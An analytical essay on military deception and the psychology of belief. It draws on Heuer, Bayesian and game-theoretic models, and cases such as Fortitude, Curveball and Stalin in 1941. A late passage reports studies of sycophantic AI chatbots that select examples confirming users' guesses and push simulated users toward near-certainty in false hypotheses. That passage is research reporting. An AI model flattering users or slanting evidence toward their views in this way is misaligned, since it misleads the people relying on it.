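Analysts usually receive evidence in small pieces over weeks or months. No single report is strong enough to overturn their view, so they explain each one away and may never ask what the reports mean together. Israeli officers made this mistake on the night before the Hamas attack, when they found a harmless explanation for each of five warning signs.

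Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 5% and then sees five independent signs, each twice as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. One sign should raise his estimate to just under 10%, and all five should raise it to 63%. If he dismisses each sign as too weak to matter and starts again from 5% the next morning, he will never become alarmed. An attacker who cannot hide his preparations therefore does better to reveal them gradually.

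Heuer reported that in experiments, extra information generally made people much more confident in their judgements without making those judgements more accurate. He thought they read the new material as further support for the view they already held. He acknowledged that accuracy can improve when the evidence is highly diagnostic, meaning that it is expected under one hypothesis but not under its rivals.

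### Consistent, doubtful and missing evidence

People put more confidence in a few reports that agree than in many that partly conflict. Heuer gave the example of analysts judging the political attitudes of Soviet officers from a handful of cases. If the officers were evenly divided on some question, three chosen at random would still all agree a quarter of the time, so their agreement would be weak evidence of what officers in general thought, even though it would look impressive.

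A deceiver can make a target's sources agree by controlling as many of them as possible. A few reports may be enough if nothing credible contradicts them. In 1944, Garbo and Brutus supported each other's accounts of Patton's army, but the same British organisation controlled both agents.

People also find it hard to reason with evidence that is only probably true. According to Heuer, they tend to decide whether a source is reliable, then either ignore its report completely or treat it as certain. This leads to overconfidence, especially when a conclusion depends on several reports. If a conclusion requires three independent reports to be accurate, and each has an 80% chance of being accurate, the chance that all three are is only 51%. This helps the deceiver because the target stops discounting a doubtful report after accepting it. Curveball's claims similarly came to be treated as more certain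 on their way into the official American estimate.

Missing evidence is easy to overlook too. In an experiment that Heuer describes, researchers gave one group a full diagram of what could go wrong with a system and another group a version with branches missing. Even experts failed to notice gaps that should have been obvious, and their judgements suffered. Leaving something out is therefore less dangerous for a deceiver than adding something false. Admiral Krancke was an exception, since he noticed in April 1944 that the ports of south-east England were empty.

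Heuer summarises these studies without giving the size of the effects. The studies indicate which way people err, but not how often this would lead an analyst to the wrong conclusion.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested what happens when people learn that the evidence for a belief was false. Their participants, 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, had to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. The researchers gave them fake scores that bore no relation to their answers, then told them the scores were fake. The participants still judged their ability partly by those scores, and so did observers who had only watched.

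Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, found the same with beliefs about other people. They gave participants two invented case studies suggesting either that people who take risks make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. The belief survived after the researchers admitted inventing the cases. They also asked some participants to explain the supposed link in writing, and the results suggested that working out a reason for a belief helps it persist. Heuer suggested, in what he called a somewhat speculative explanation, that the reason still sounds plausible after the evidence for it has been discredited.

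A double agent's employers may therefore go on believing what he told them after they learn that the enemy controls him. Heuer also described how continuing to believe the agent's reports can give an officer a reason to doubt that the enemy controls him.

Later research broadly supports the finding but shows its limits. In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) showed students a video of a theft, then asked leading questions that mentioned a red jacket instead of a grey one and a stolen camera instead of a wallet. About a week later, some of the students who had received an ordinary explanation of the deception still gave the false details. In a second study, with 439 participants, the effect disappeared when the researchers gave a fuller explanation that named the false details.

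Intelligence services often cannot give their analysts such a specific correction. They may discover that an agent is under enemy control without knowing which of his reports were false, because double agents send a lot of true material to keep their employers' trust. The analysts are then in much the same position as the students who learned only that there had been a deception.

Corrections also vary in how well they work. Greenspan and Loftus cite a study in which nearly 40% of schoolchildren still firmly believed in an invented childhood event, such as an abduction by a UFO, after learning the truth. In another study they describe, researchers persuaded people that they had once ridden in a hot-air balloon, then told them this was false. More than half withdrew the memory, 38% still had images of the ride but no longer believed in it, and only one person kept both the memory and the belief.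 Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn’t he?*, found mixed evidence that retracted claims go on affecting what people think of someone.

### Uneven scrutiny

People may also examine unwelcome or surprising evidence more critically than evidence they agree with. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about one study suggesting that the penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Both groups found the study they agreed with more convincing, and on average reported that their views had become stronger.

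This explanation combines two claims, that people judge evidence unevenly and that contrary evidence fails to move them. According to Hobart and William Smith Colleges, 2019 research by the psychologist Stephanie Anglin, and a later replication and extension, cast doubt on the second claim by challenging the idea that people keep or even strengthen their beliefs when they meet evidence against them. Anglin also points out that someone who reads two studies with opposite findings may have no good reason to change his mind.

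A deception can work simply because analysts check reports that contradict their view harder than reports that support it, which gives a forgery that fits their view a better chance of getting through. American analysts explained away the satellite photographs that contradicted Curveball more readily than they questioned Curveball himself. They could have changed their minds if shown better evidence, but because they checked unevenly, they were less likely to look for it.

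### Experiments with intelligence analysts

Most of these experiments used students. Martin Tolcott, Freeman Marvin and Paul Lehner (1989) came closer to real intelligence work by asking US Army intelligence analysts to judge which route an enemy would use to attack. The analysts then received further reports, only some of which supported their first choice. Their confidence generally rose as the situation developed, whichever route they had chosen. They gave more weight to supporting reports and often dismissed contrary ones as unimportant or deceptive.

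Lehner and other colleagues (2008) gave participants a longer and more complicated problem, the cause of the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. They also found confirmation bias, and a structured method of analysis reduced it only in participants without professional experience in analysis.

These results give no reason to think that professional training removes the bias. They also do not show that training makes it worse, since experienced people might resist an unfamiliar method for other reasons. The results do not measure how often a real intelligence staff would accept a false report. An analyst can give supporting evidence too much weight and still reach the right answer if the evidence is strong enough or the first guess was correct.

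Heuer gathered informal evidence by discussing the laboratory findings with experienced analysts on training courses, who broadly agreed that the same processes influenced their work. He also successfully repeated several of the experiments in class, but the groups were small and he did not publish the results. The analysts' agreement suggests that the findings matched their experience, but it is weaker evidence that the biases caused particular mistakes, because people often don't know why they reached a conclusion.

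Specialists may also explain the actions of the country they study differently from those of other countries. Heuer learned from CIA analysts that specialists on the Soviet Union tended to attribute Soviet actions to the pressures on Soviet leaders, and Chinese actions to the nature of the Chinese. Specialists on China tended to do the reverse. Knowing a country well seems to have made analysts more aware of its leaders' difficulties, but not of those the other country's leaders faced. Heuer warned that people who attribute a rival's behaviour to its character are more likely to mistake accidents or blunders for hostile plans.

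### Expecting and hoping

A target may accept a false report because he expects it to be true or because he wants it to be, and it is often hard to tell which. Stalin expected Hitler to deal with Britain first and also wanted to avoid a war in 1941, so either the expectation or the wish could explain why he rejected warnings of a German invasion.

Some of the experiments separate expectation from hope. People shown a blurred picture of a puppy had no reason to hope it was a grand piano, and few students can have cared whether cautious people make good firefighters. The experiment with suicide notes is less clear, because participants who thought they had done well had a reason to want to keep thinking so. But the observers also kept the false impression, although their own ability was not in question. Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment cannot separate the two, because people who support the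 death penalty usually both believe that it works and want it to.

In war, deceivers have often exploited fears. Hitler did not want the Allies to land in Greece or Norway, but he kept divisions in both places in case they did. McClellan's belief that he was outnumbered was just as unwelcome. Expectation explains these cases better than hope does, though an unwelcome belief can still be useful to the person who holds it. A general who reports a large enemy army can ask for reinforcements, and he has an excuse if he loses.

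Hope may still make a false belief harder to correct. Greenspan and Loftus cite a review that found correction especially difficult in some areas, including politics, where people often care which side is right. But political falsehoods are more likely than stories invented for experiments to come from several sources, which could also explain the difficulty.

### Deadlines, commitments and superiors

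Some errors that look like individual bias come from the way an intelligence organisation works. Heuer noted that decision-makers most want an explanation in the first two or three days after an event, when there is seldom enough evidence for a good one. An analyst who has to answer at once must rely largely on his idea of how the country involved usually behaves. Once he has put his answer in writing, he and his office both have an interest in defending it.

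Laboratory evidence on commitment is indirect. Psychologists have long held that people adjust their opinions to fit what they have done, especially if they acted freely. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, researchers in 39 laboratories tested this by prompting nearly 4,900 people to act against their own beliefs. Participants' attitudes shifted whether or not they had acted by choice, contrary to the theory's main prediction. An analyst might therefore come to believe an estimate that his superiors told him to write. But the participants, unlike the people Heuer described, had no careers to protect.

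Some analysts may report a false conclusion without believing it. After Stalin wrote an obscenity on Merkulov's warning in June 1941, any official who knew of it had good reason to soften the next warning. If the German army's intelligence officers really doubled their figures because they expected the SS to cut them, they were reporting numbers they knew to be wrong. A deceiver can benefit in both cases because he only needs the decision-maker to receive a report that supports the false picture. Training analysts to reason better would do little to prevent this kind of error.

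Analysts' assigned work can also shape their expectations. Heuer thought that people employed to watch for an attack would overestimate the chance of one, because they had learned the warning signs and rehearsed what would happen. He thought they would be extremely difficult to persuade that no attack was coming, though a run of false alarms might wear them down.

The effect of these organisational causes is hard to measure. In the report by Daniel and colleagues, Ronald Sherwin examined four theories of how organisations communicate and process information. He found useful clues in each, but concluded that they needed more exact data than the history of deception could provide. For the same reason, historians can more easily show that an analyst faced a deadline or knew his superior's opinion than show what he would have written otherwise.

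### Laboratory evidence and hindsight

In most of these experiments, nobody chose evidence to suit a particular participant's beliefs. Students looking at blurred pictures, for example, had no particular reason to suspect a trick. An adversary could make the biases more harmful by choosing evidence that exploits them, but having an adversary also gives analysts a reason to be suspicious, which might make them more careful.

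Daniel and colleagues doubted that suspicion would be enough to protect a target. Summarising Heuer, they wrote that a target who has been warned about deception will still tend to favour his first hypothesis and the analogies he knows best. One reason may be that analysts can use the possibility of deception to dismiss reports that contradict them, as Tolcott's did. Heuer also warned that deception is an attractive explanation because it makes confusing events look orderly, and that almost any evidence can be made to fit it. He blamed this for the CIA's difficulty in deciding whether Yuri Nosenko, an apparent Soviet defector, was genuine.

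Experiments in which researchers lie to participants do involve a deceiver, but Greenspan and Loftus note that people who learn an experimenter has lied may suspect that the explanation is another trick. Some participants may have kept their false beliefs because they no longer trusted the person correcting them, which would be a fairly reasonable response.

Historical cases involve real adversaries, but their weakness is that the historian already knows which reports were true. Eli Zeira won credit in the spring of 1973 for his confidence that war was unlikely, but that autumn the same confidence made him an example of a man blinded by his assumptions. Heuer accepted that it is hard to prove that a particular cognitive bias was the main cause of any historical mistake, and he used his own cases only as plausible illustrations.

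### The agent the British could not discredit

One case shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart. The British tried to expose one of their double agents to the Germans, presumably reasoning that if one was easy to spot, the rest would seem genuine by comparison, but the Germans went on trusting him. Heuer took the story from John Masterman, who chaired the Twenty Committee.

All of Heuer's mechanisms could have contributed. The Germans would have formed an opinion of the agent before he did anything suspicious. If his mistakes reached them one at a time, they could have blamed each on nerves or carelessness. They might have kept believing the earlier reports they had accepted, and so doubted the evidence against him. His case officer would also have had personal reasons to defend him, since admitting the truth would have meant telling Berlin that he himself had been passing on British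 inventions.

Another explanation is that the Germans took the evidence seriously but misread it. They might have reasoned that a competent British service would never let a controlled agent behave so clumsily, and concluded that he must be genuine. If so, the more obvious the British made his treachery, the less the Germans would have believed it. The Belgians had misread the captured German plans in much the same way in 1940.

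The best way to decide between these explanations would be to read what his German controllers wrote about him at the time. If they noted each suspicious act and found an excuse for it, that would support Heuer's account. If they wrote that the mistakes were too obvious to be British work, the cause was their opinion of the enemy. If they doubted him in private notes but vouched for him to Berlin, the cause was their unwillingness to report their doubts to their superiors.

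## Would a perfectly rational target also be deceived?

A target who made none of the errors that psychologists have studied could still be deceived, and strengthening his belief would still be easier than reversing it. If he already holds the belief strongly, he needs little extra evidence to act on it, but he would need much more to act on the opposite belief.

"Perfectly rational" here means that the target follows Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that specifies how much new evidence should change a belief. A rational target can still be ignorant. He may not know, for instance, that the enemy wrote the report on his desk.

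### Two reports or four

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 0.8 is the same as odds of 4 to 1. The probability someone gives a claim before seeing a new piece of evidence is his prior. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival claim is true. The rule is then:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a German commander in 1944 thinks there is an 80% chance the Allies will land at Calais and a 20% chance they will land in Normandy. He will commit his reserves to one of them once he is 95% sure (odds of 19 to 1). His reports are independent, and each is three times as likely to name the right place as the wrong one.

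| Reports received | Belief in Calais if all name Calais | Belief in Normandy if all name Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.95 |

A deceiver needs two false reports to make the commander act on Calais and four to make him act on Normandy. This difference arises even though the commander gives every report the same weight, so Magruder's principle doesn't depend on confirmation bias. Bias could still make the difference larger.

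The commander's preconception is worth about one and a quarter reports, because it sets the starting odds at four to one and each report triples the odds. It reduces the number of reports needed to confirm it by that amount, and increases the number needed to overturn it by the same amount. If the commander insisted on 99% certainty, the deceiver would need three reports to confirm the preconception and six to overturn it. These counts assume that all reports are equally strong. A single captured document 76 times as likely under a Normandy plan as under a Calais plan would also be enough to overturn the preconception at the original threshold.

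A rational target's preconception gives the deceiver much less protection against the truth. Two genuine reports naming Normandy would cut the probability the commander assigns to Calais from 0.80 to 0.31. Heuer thought that a target would probably explain away a leak of the real plan, but a rational target would do so only if he had good reason to doubt the leak.

### Why a rational target trusts sources that agree with him

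The commander may not know how good a source is. Suppose he thinks a new agent is equally likely to be accurate (right 90% of the time) or worthless (right 50% of the time). An accurate agent would name Calais with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a worthless one with probability 0.5. If the agent names Calais, the chance that the agent is accurate rises from 0.50 to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50), or about 0.60. If the agent names Normandy, it falls to about 0.34.

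*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models the news business using this effect. Consumers in the model are Bayesian but unsure which outlets are good, so they think better of an outlet whose reports match what they already expect. Outlets therefore slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs to gain a reputation for quality, even though this can leave everyone worse off. The slant is smaller when consumers get independent evidence of the truth. Unlike these outlets, which want the reputation for its own sake, a deceiver wants it so that the target will believe a later lie.

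Doubt about the source also increases the deceiver's advantage in arguing for Calais rather than Normandy. If all the reports come from one agent, he has to name Calais three times to make the commander 95% confident, but Normandy eight times. His early Normandy reports are partly wasted because they make him look worthless. A deceiver arguing for Normandy would do better with several agents of equally uncertain quality, since six reporting once each would be enough.

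A rational target can use a belief to judge a source and also let the source's report strengthen that belief, provided that the target does both in one step. The first Calais report should raise the commander's belief from 0.80 to 0.90. If he raised his trust in the agent to 0.60 and then used that higher trust to reassess the same report, he would count the report twice and reach 0.92.

Two rational people can also come to disagree about a source. A colleague who gave Calais a probability of only 0.2 would lower his trust in the agent to 0.34 after the same report, though he would still raise his probability for Calais to 0.37. The economists Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang studied people who learn which sources to trust by comparing reports with their own reasoning. They found that small biases in that reasoning can cause large differences in trust and make people overconfident. The disagreements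 can be about as large when people see varied sources as when they see only sources on their own side.

Intelligence services try to judge agents by their record instead. If the new agent gets five checkable facts right, the chance that he is accurate rather than worthless rises from 0.50 to 0.95. But a controlled agent who sends true material will pass the same test. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) describes a 1985 model by the economist Joel Sobel in which an enemy tells the truth until a lie is important enough to sacrifice his reputation for. The British did much the same with Garbo, who sent a true warning of the invasion too late for it to be useful.

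### When the enemy may control the source

The commander can allow for deception. Suppose he now knows that an honest agent is right 90% of the time, so that an honest report naming Calais has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. One such report would take him from 0.80 to 0.97. Suppose also that the enemy controls half of these agents and has them name Calais whatever the real plan. The probability of a report naming Calais is then:

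- if the landing will be at Calais, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95
- if it will be in Normandy, 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55

The likelihood ratio for a report naming Calais falls from 9 to 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.7, so the report raises his belief only to 0.87. A report naming Normandy keeps its full ratio of 9, because no controlled agent would send it, and should cut his belief in Calais to 0.31. A commander who discounted every agent's reports equally would give too little weight to reports naming Normandy, which are his best evidence.

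To apply this discount, he has to know what fraction of the agents the enemy controls. If he thinks it is one in ten, the ratio is 4.8, and a single report raises his confidence to just over 95%. The British controlled every German agent in the country, so the true ratio was 1 and the agents' reports about Calais provided no evidence.

The target also has to know what a controlled agent would say. If he believes controlled agents always name the wrong place, a report naming Calais is slight evidence for Normandy and lowers his probability for Calais to 0.77. An enemy who foresees this can have the agents name the right place instead.

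The commander's conclusion also depends on whether the enemy controls the agents separately or all together. If each agent has his own 50% chance of being under control, three reports naming Calais raise the commander's belief past 95%. If there is a 50% chance that the enemy controls the whole network, no number of reports can raise it that far. His belief peaks at 0.88 after two reports and falls to 0.84 after ten, because at least one of ten honest agents, each right 90% of the time, would probably have disagreed. The Germans needed this calculation when Garbo and Brutus agreed about Patton's army, but it would have helped only if they had thought common control was a serious possibility.

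### A target who misreads the evidence

Economists have also modelled targets who are not fully rational. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models a person who considers two hypotheses equally likely at first and then receives a series of independent signals. Once he favours one hypothesis, he sometimes misreads a signal against it as a signal for it. He doesn't know that he does this, and he otherwise follows Bayes' rule.

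A biased target is usually overconfident, because he has received more contrary evidence than he realises. If the evidence he thinks he has seen is nearly balanced, an observer who knew about his bias might conclude that the hypothesis he thinks less likely is actually more likely. His best guess is still right most of the time. But if the bias is severe or each piece of evidence is weak, he may become almost certain of a false hypothesis and remain so however much evidence he receives.

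Applying their assumption to the commander shows how severe the bias has to be. Suppose the landing will be in Normandy, and three in four genuine reports point there. While he favours Calais, he misreads half of the reports that name Normandy. About 62.5% of all the reports then seem to him to support Calais, so on average his confidence in Calais grows. There is a 64% chance that he never comes to think Normandy more likely. For his belief to drift the wrong way on average, he has to misread more than a third of the contrary reports. If only 60% of the genuine reports point to the right place, that threshold falls to one in six.

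A rational commander with the same prior would also have been easier to deceive into expecting a landing at Calais than one at Normandy, but a steady supply of genuine reports would eventually have corrected him. Bias therefore makes a false belief last longer. It also makes it even harder to convince the commander that the landing will be at Normandy when it will be at Calais. The biased commander counts half of the false reports naming Normandy as evidence for Calais, so on average they have no effect until he happens to change his mind.

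Even after a deceiver changes a target's mind, the target may need more evidence before he acts. Rabin and Schrag show that someone who has only recently changed his mind is likely to be underconfident in his new view, because until then he was misreading evidence in its favour.

Rabin and Schrag's model doesn't cover someone who stops reading new reports once he is fairly sure. They point out that this can be rational if reading them takes a lot of time or effort. It would help a deceiver, since a busy commander who already expects a landing at Calais might never open the file on Normandy.

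### Why listen to an enemy at all?

So far, the commander has treated reports as evidence of a certain strength, but when the enemy writes them, their strength depends on what the enemy expects him to do with them. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) models the Normandy landing as a game in which the attacker first sends a message about where he will attack. Sending the message takes no resources and doesn't commit him to anything. Economists call such messages cheap talk. The attacker would rather win at Calais than in Normandy, and the defender knows it.

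If both sides are fully rational and one side's gain is the other's loss, the attacker's message must be worthless to the defender. If it carried information, the defender would use it to defend himself better, so the attacker would gain by sending a message that revealed nothing. In equilibrium, where each side is making its best reply to the other, the defender therefore ignores the message.

Suppose a successful attack is worth 2 at Calais and 1 in Normandy, and a failed attack is worth nothing. The defender's best plan is to guard Calais with probability 2/3, and the attacker's is to land in Normandy with probability 2/3. The most likely outcome, with probability 4/9, is that the attacker lands in Normandy while the defender guards Calais. This is what happened in 1944, but in this game it happens without any deception.

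Yet enemies do listen to each other. Crawford explains this by supposing that many players think only a few steps ahead. The simplest defender believes the attacker's message. An attacker who expects this lies. A defender who expects a lie does the opposite of what the message suggests, and an attacker who expects that tells the truth. Crawford also includes sophisticated players, who know how common each type is and choose the best response to that mix.

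If sophisticated players are common, the message is again worthless. If they are rare, a sophisticated attacker sends whichever message fools the most common type of defender, then attacks in Normandy. He doesn't feint at Normandy and attack Calais, although that would be worth more, because if everyone expected this of sophisticated attackers, one of them could send the other message, pass for a simpler player and do better in Normandy.

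A sophisticated defender can also lose, and can know in advance that he might. Suppose that of every ten attackers who would name Calais as their target, four go there and six go to Normandy. The payoffs are the same as before, so the defender loses 2 if Calais is attacked unguarded and 1 if Normandy is. Over the ten attacks, he loses 6 × 1 = 6 if he guards Calais and 4 × 2 = 8 if he guards Normandy. He should therefore guard Calais even though he thinks an attack on Normandy is more likely. A deceiver can exploit what the target fears losing as well as what he believes.

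Crawford's other example comes from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. Cao Cao, a defeated general, can escape by an easy main road or by the dreadful Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao has read that a weak force should make a show of strength, so he takes the fires for a bluff and walks into the ambush. Kongming sent a true message and relied on Cao Cao's preconception about how deceivers behave. The story is fiction, but the Belgians made a similar mistake with the German plans in 1940.

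Laboratory players are also more trusting than the theory predicts. Crawford describes an experiment by Joseph Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose a number. The receiver did best by matching the true number, while the sender did best if the receiver chose a number 0, 1 or 2 higher. When the gap was 2, a fully rational receiver should have ignored the message and chosen 3. The messages still influenced the actual receivers' choices, and the senders told the truth more often than fully rational senders would have.

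Crawford admits that the real history was much more complex than his game. Fortitude was not quite cheap talk, since it took years of work and the Germans could check some of what they heard. The defender in the game also has no preconception in the usual sense. He guards Calais because a loss there would be worse and because of what he thinks about his opponent's reasoning. The game explains why a deceiver might feint at the obvious place, but it doesn't test whether exploiting an existing belief is easier than creating a new one.

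### When the target knows the deceiver's rule

Messages can still influence a rational target if the sender commits to a known rule for choosing them. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, after a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. In their example, a prosecutor raises the conviction rate even though the judge knows exactly how he chooses his evidence.

The commander's case works in the same way. Suppose the attacker always names Calais when he will land there, and names it 21% of the time when he will land in Normandy. A commander who knows this rule and hears "Calais" should be 95% sure the landing will be there, so he acts. The attacker therefore fools him in 21% of Normandy landings. With the reverse rule, which persuades the commander of Normandy when the landing is at Calais, the attacker can fool him only 1.3% of the time. Even when the target fully knows the method,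 deception that fits his preconception succeeds sixteen times as often.

The commander still gains from listening on average, because "Calais" is right 95% of the time and "Normandy" is always right. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) proves that even a receiver whose updating is biased is no worse off on average under any such scheme than if he heard nothing. The paper also shows that a sender who wrongly takes the receiver for a perfect Bayesian can help him, by choosing messages poorly suited to influencing him, or hurt him, by accidentally leading him to a poor decision.

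Few generals could commit themselves like this. Once an attacker has decided on Normandy, he always wants to name Calais as the target, and a defending commander who expects this learns nothing from the message. The closest practical equivalent may be a network in which some agents remain honest, so the deceiver cannot corrupt every report.

### Sources that select what the target hears

A source can mislead without inventing anything. Suppose an agent holds two genuine reports of the kind in the table and passes on one that names Calais whenever he has one. A commander who doesn't account for this selection gives the report a likelihood ratio of 3, but the correct ratio is 2.1. If the agent chose from ten reports, the correct ratio would be 1.06, because there is a 94% chance that at least one would name Calais even if the landing were in Normandy.

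*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) examines a sender who can run extra experiments in private and reveal only the results he likes, so the receiver doesn't know how many were run. The paper distinguishes the receiver's naive belief, which takes the disclosed results at face value, from the belief he should hold once he suspects that there are others. To correct his own naive belief, the commander would have to estimate how many reports the agent had left out.

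Two other papers from 2026 study AI chatbots, which tend to confirm whatever their users think. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) considers a Bayesian who states a hypothesis and receives examples generated as if it were true. He wrongly takes them for a fair sample of the world. Across many such people, the average belief in each hypothesis doesn't change, so nobody learns anything, but each person grows more certain of the hypothesis he started with.

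An experiment tested this with 557 people, who saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had three rounds to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might next see 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the rule and so can't show that the guess is wrong. When the chatbot chose examples to fit the guess, 8.4% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% with an ordinary chatbot and 29.5% with random even numbers. When it chose examples to contradict the guess, 14.1% found the rule, which was still fewer than with random numbers. The difference between confirming and contradicting examples could have been chance.

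*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations of 100 rounds. The user begins undecided between two hypotheses and voices an opinion in each round, and the chatbot either reports a random fact or says whatever best supports that opinion. When the chatbot always supports the user's opinion, half of the simulated users become at least 99% sure of the false hypothesis. Even when it does so only 10% of the time, significantly more users become that sure of the false hypothesis than with an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, and the same is true of telling users that the chatbot may be flattering them.

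These simulated users are unbiased, and they go wrong because a biased source chooses their evidence. However, the chatbot will confirm a true belief as readily as a false one, whereas a military deceiver wants the target to hold one particular belief. This method therefore suits him only if the target already leans toward that belief.

The order and size of the pieces can matter as well. A perfect Bayesian reaches the same belief whether he receives two reports separately or together, but someone who moves only halfway towards the correct belief each time does not. Starting from 0.80, he reaches 0.89 if the reports arrive together and 0.91 if they arrive separately. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a sender can gain from using several signals against cautious updaters of this kind. Dividing up evidence can therefore help a deceiver who wants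 the target to notice it, as well as one who hopes the target will dismiss each sign.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models have only two hypotheses, and the German commanders had at least three. If the only options were Normandy and Calais, a landing in Normandy would end all belief in Calais. Suppose instead that a commander's 0.8 for Calais combines 0.4 for a landing there alone and 0.4 for a diversion in Normandy followed by a main attack at Calais. The landing in Normandy rules out only the first of these, so his belief that the main attack will come at Calais falls to 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. This is why the deceivers needed Patton's imaginary army, which made a diversion plausible. A model that starts with a fixed list of hypotheses can't show how the target came to consider a new one.

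The models also assume that the target is one person with one threshold for action. Rundstedt, Rommel and Hitler held different views and controlled different divisions, and a report could change on its way to them. The models usually leave out the effort each report takes, too. A deceiver who already runs a trusted network may be able to send two extra messages with almost no effort, which would reduce the advantage of working with a preconception.

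The likelihood ratio is the hardest quantity to establish, because officers sometimes recorded whether they believed a report but rarely how surprised they would have been to receive it under a different enemy plan. Admiral Krancke came close to doing so when he noticed that the ports of south-east England were empty, yet he still expected the large landings in the Pas de Calais. He may have been biased, or he may have been so sure of Calais beforehand that it was reasonable not to change his mind over one set of photographs. His notes don't record how likely he thought a Calais landing was before he saw them.

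## How can a target guard against deception that confirms its views?

Heuer warned that greater suspicion, the obvious defence, can make a target easier to deceive. An analyst who distrusts all his reports has less evidence to go on, so he relies more on his existing beliefs. When he decides which reports are probably tricks, he will almost certainly pick the ones that don't fit those beliefs. If a deceiver has been reinforcing the beliefs, the reports the analyst rejects may be the true ones.

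Stalin mistakenly dismissed accurate warnings as disinformation in 1941. Heuer compared people in his position to a magician's audience. They watch closely because they expect a trick, and the magician uses their attention to control where they look.

Some alertness to deception helps, because an analyst who considers it for the first time may notice something he had overlooked. But American intelligence officers disagreed about whether their analysts were too suspicious or not suspicious enough, and Heuer saw no objective way to measure this. He also thought that analysts often avoid the subject because the possibility of deception weakens what little evidence they have and makes any conclusion harder to reach.

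### Collecting more intelligence

For many years the United States tried to guard against deception by collecting more intelligence. Heuer thought better satellites and sensors had helped analysts answer specific, limited questions but had done little to improve their estimates of an opponent's intentions. Extra information tends to make analysts more confident without making them more accurate, because they interpret it to fit what they already believe.

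Collecting more reports is especially unhelpful when they come from the same source as the old ones. The hundredth report based on Curveball's account did not make the first more likely to be true, but an analyst who counted reports would have thought the case for mobile laboratories was growing stronger with each one.

Heuer concluded that a counterdeception programme should concentrate on analysis and treat collection as secondary. This is sound advice about collecting more information of the same kind, but it undervalues collecting information about the source. Investigators caught Curveball in a lie by checking travel records. Analysing his reports, however carefully, would not have exposed it.

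### Giving more weight to current signs

Abraham Ben-Zvi proposed a different remedy after studying five surprise attacks: Pearl Harbor, the German invasion of the Soviet Union, China's intervention in Korea, China's attack on India in 1962 and the Arab attack on Israel in 1973. He distinguished between strategic assumptions (long-held beliefs about what an opponent wants and can do) and tactical indicators (specific reports of preparations). When both suggested that an attack was likely, the victim prepared for it. When they conflicted, the victim relied on the assumption every time. Ben-Zvi therefore advised governments to give tactical indicators more weight.

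Heuer thought this might well be good advice, since people usually err by rejecting new information too quickly, but he objected that it would also produce more false alarms. Suppose a country sees 100 alarming build-ups on its border over several decades, and five of them lead to an attack. Its analysts, who trust their assumptions, warn of one of the five attacks and raise five false alarms. If they gave more weight to the build-ups, they might warn of four attacks and raise 30 false alarms. The country would gain three warnings but also have 25 more needless mobilisations, or about eight for each extra warning.

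Accepting false alarms may make sense for a small country that an enemy could overrun in days. But false alarms eventually make people stop believing the warnings, as Israel found after its false alarm in the spring of 1973.

Ben-Zvi's advice also works better against some deceivers than others. In 1973 the Egyptians moved real troops into position and expected the Israelis, given their assumptions, to explain them away, so more attention to the troops would have helped. In 1944 many of the current signs were false, so a German officer who gave more weight to the latest radio traffic from Kent would have become more certain that an army was waiting there. Current signs deserve extra weight only if they would have been hard for the opponent to fake.

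### Comparing several hypotheses

Analysts often ask only whether a report supports the explanation they favour, so they don't notice when it fits other explanations equally well. Heuer thought that systematically testing alternative hypotheses was one of the keys to uncovering deception, and he later developed a method for doing so, called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH).

The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. He works along each row, marking whether the evidence is consistent with each hypothesis, and sets aside any evidence that fits them all. He then prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. Finally, he checks whether his conclusion depends on a few doubtful items, and lists future events that would support or contradict it.

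Suppose a defender expects a landing at A, and the enemy might land at B instead. The deception needs a column of its own.

| Evidence | Landing at A | Landing at B, no deception | Landing at B, deception pointing to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents report a large army facing A | Fits | Against | Fits |
| Radio traffic comes from an army facing A | Fits | Against | Fits |
| Photographs show few landing craft in the ports facing A | Against | Fits | Fits |
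| Fuel and ammunition are building up opposite B | Against | Fits | Fits |
| An agent known to be under enemy control reports an army facing A | Against | Against | Fits |
| Items against | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The agents' reports and the radio traffic fit a real landing at A and a deception equally well, so the defender can't use them to choose between those two. He may still think the matter is settled, because they count against an ordinary landing at B.

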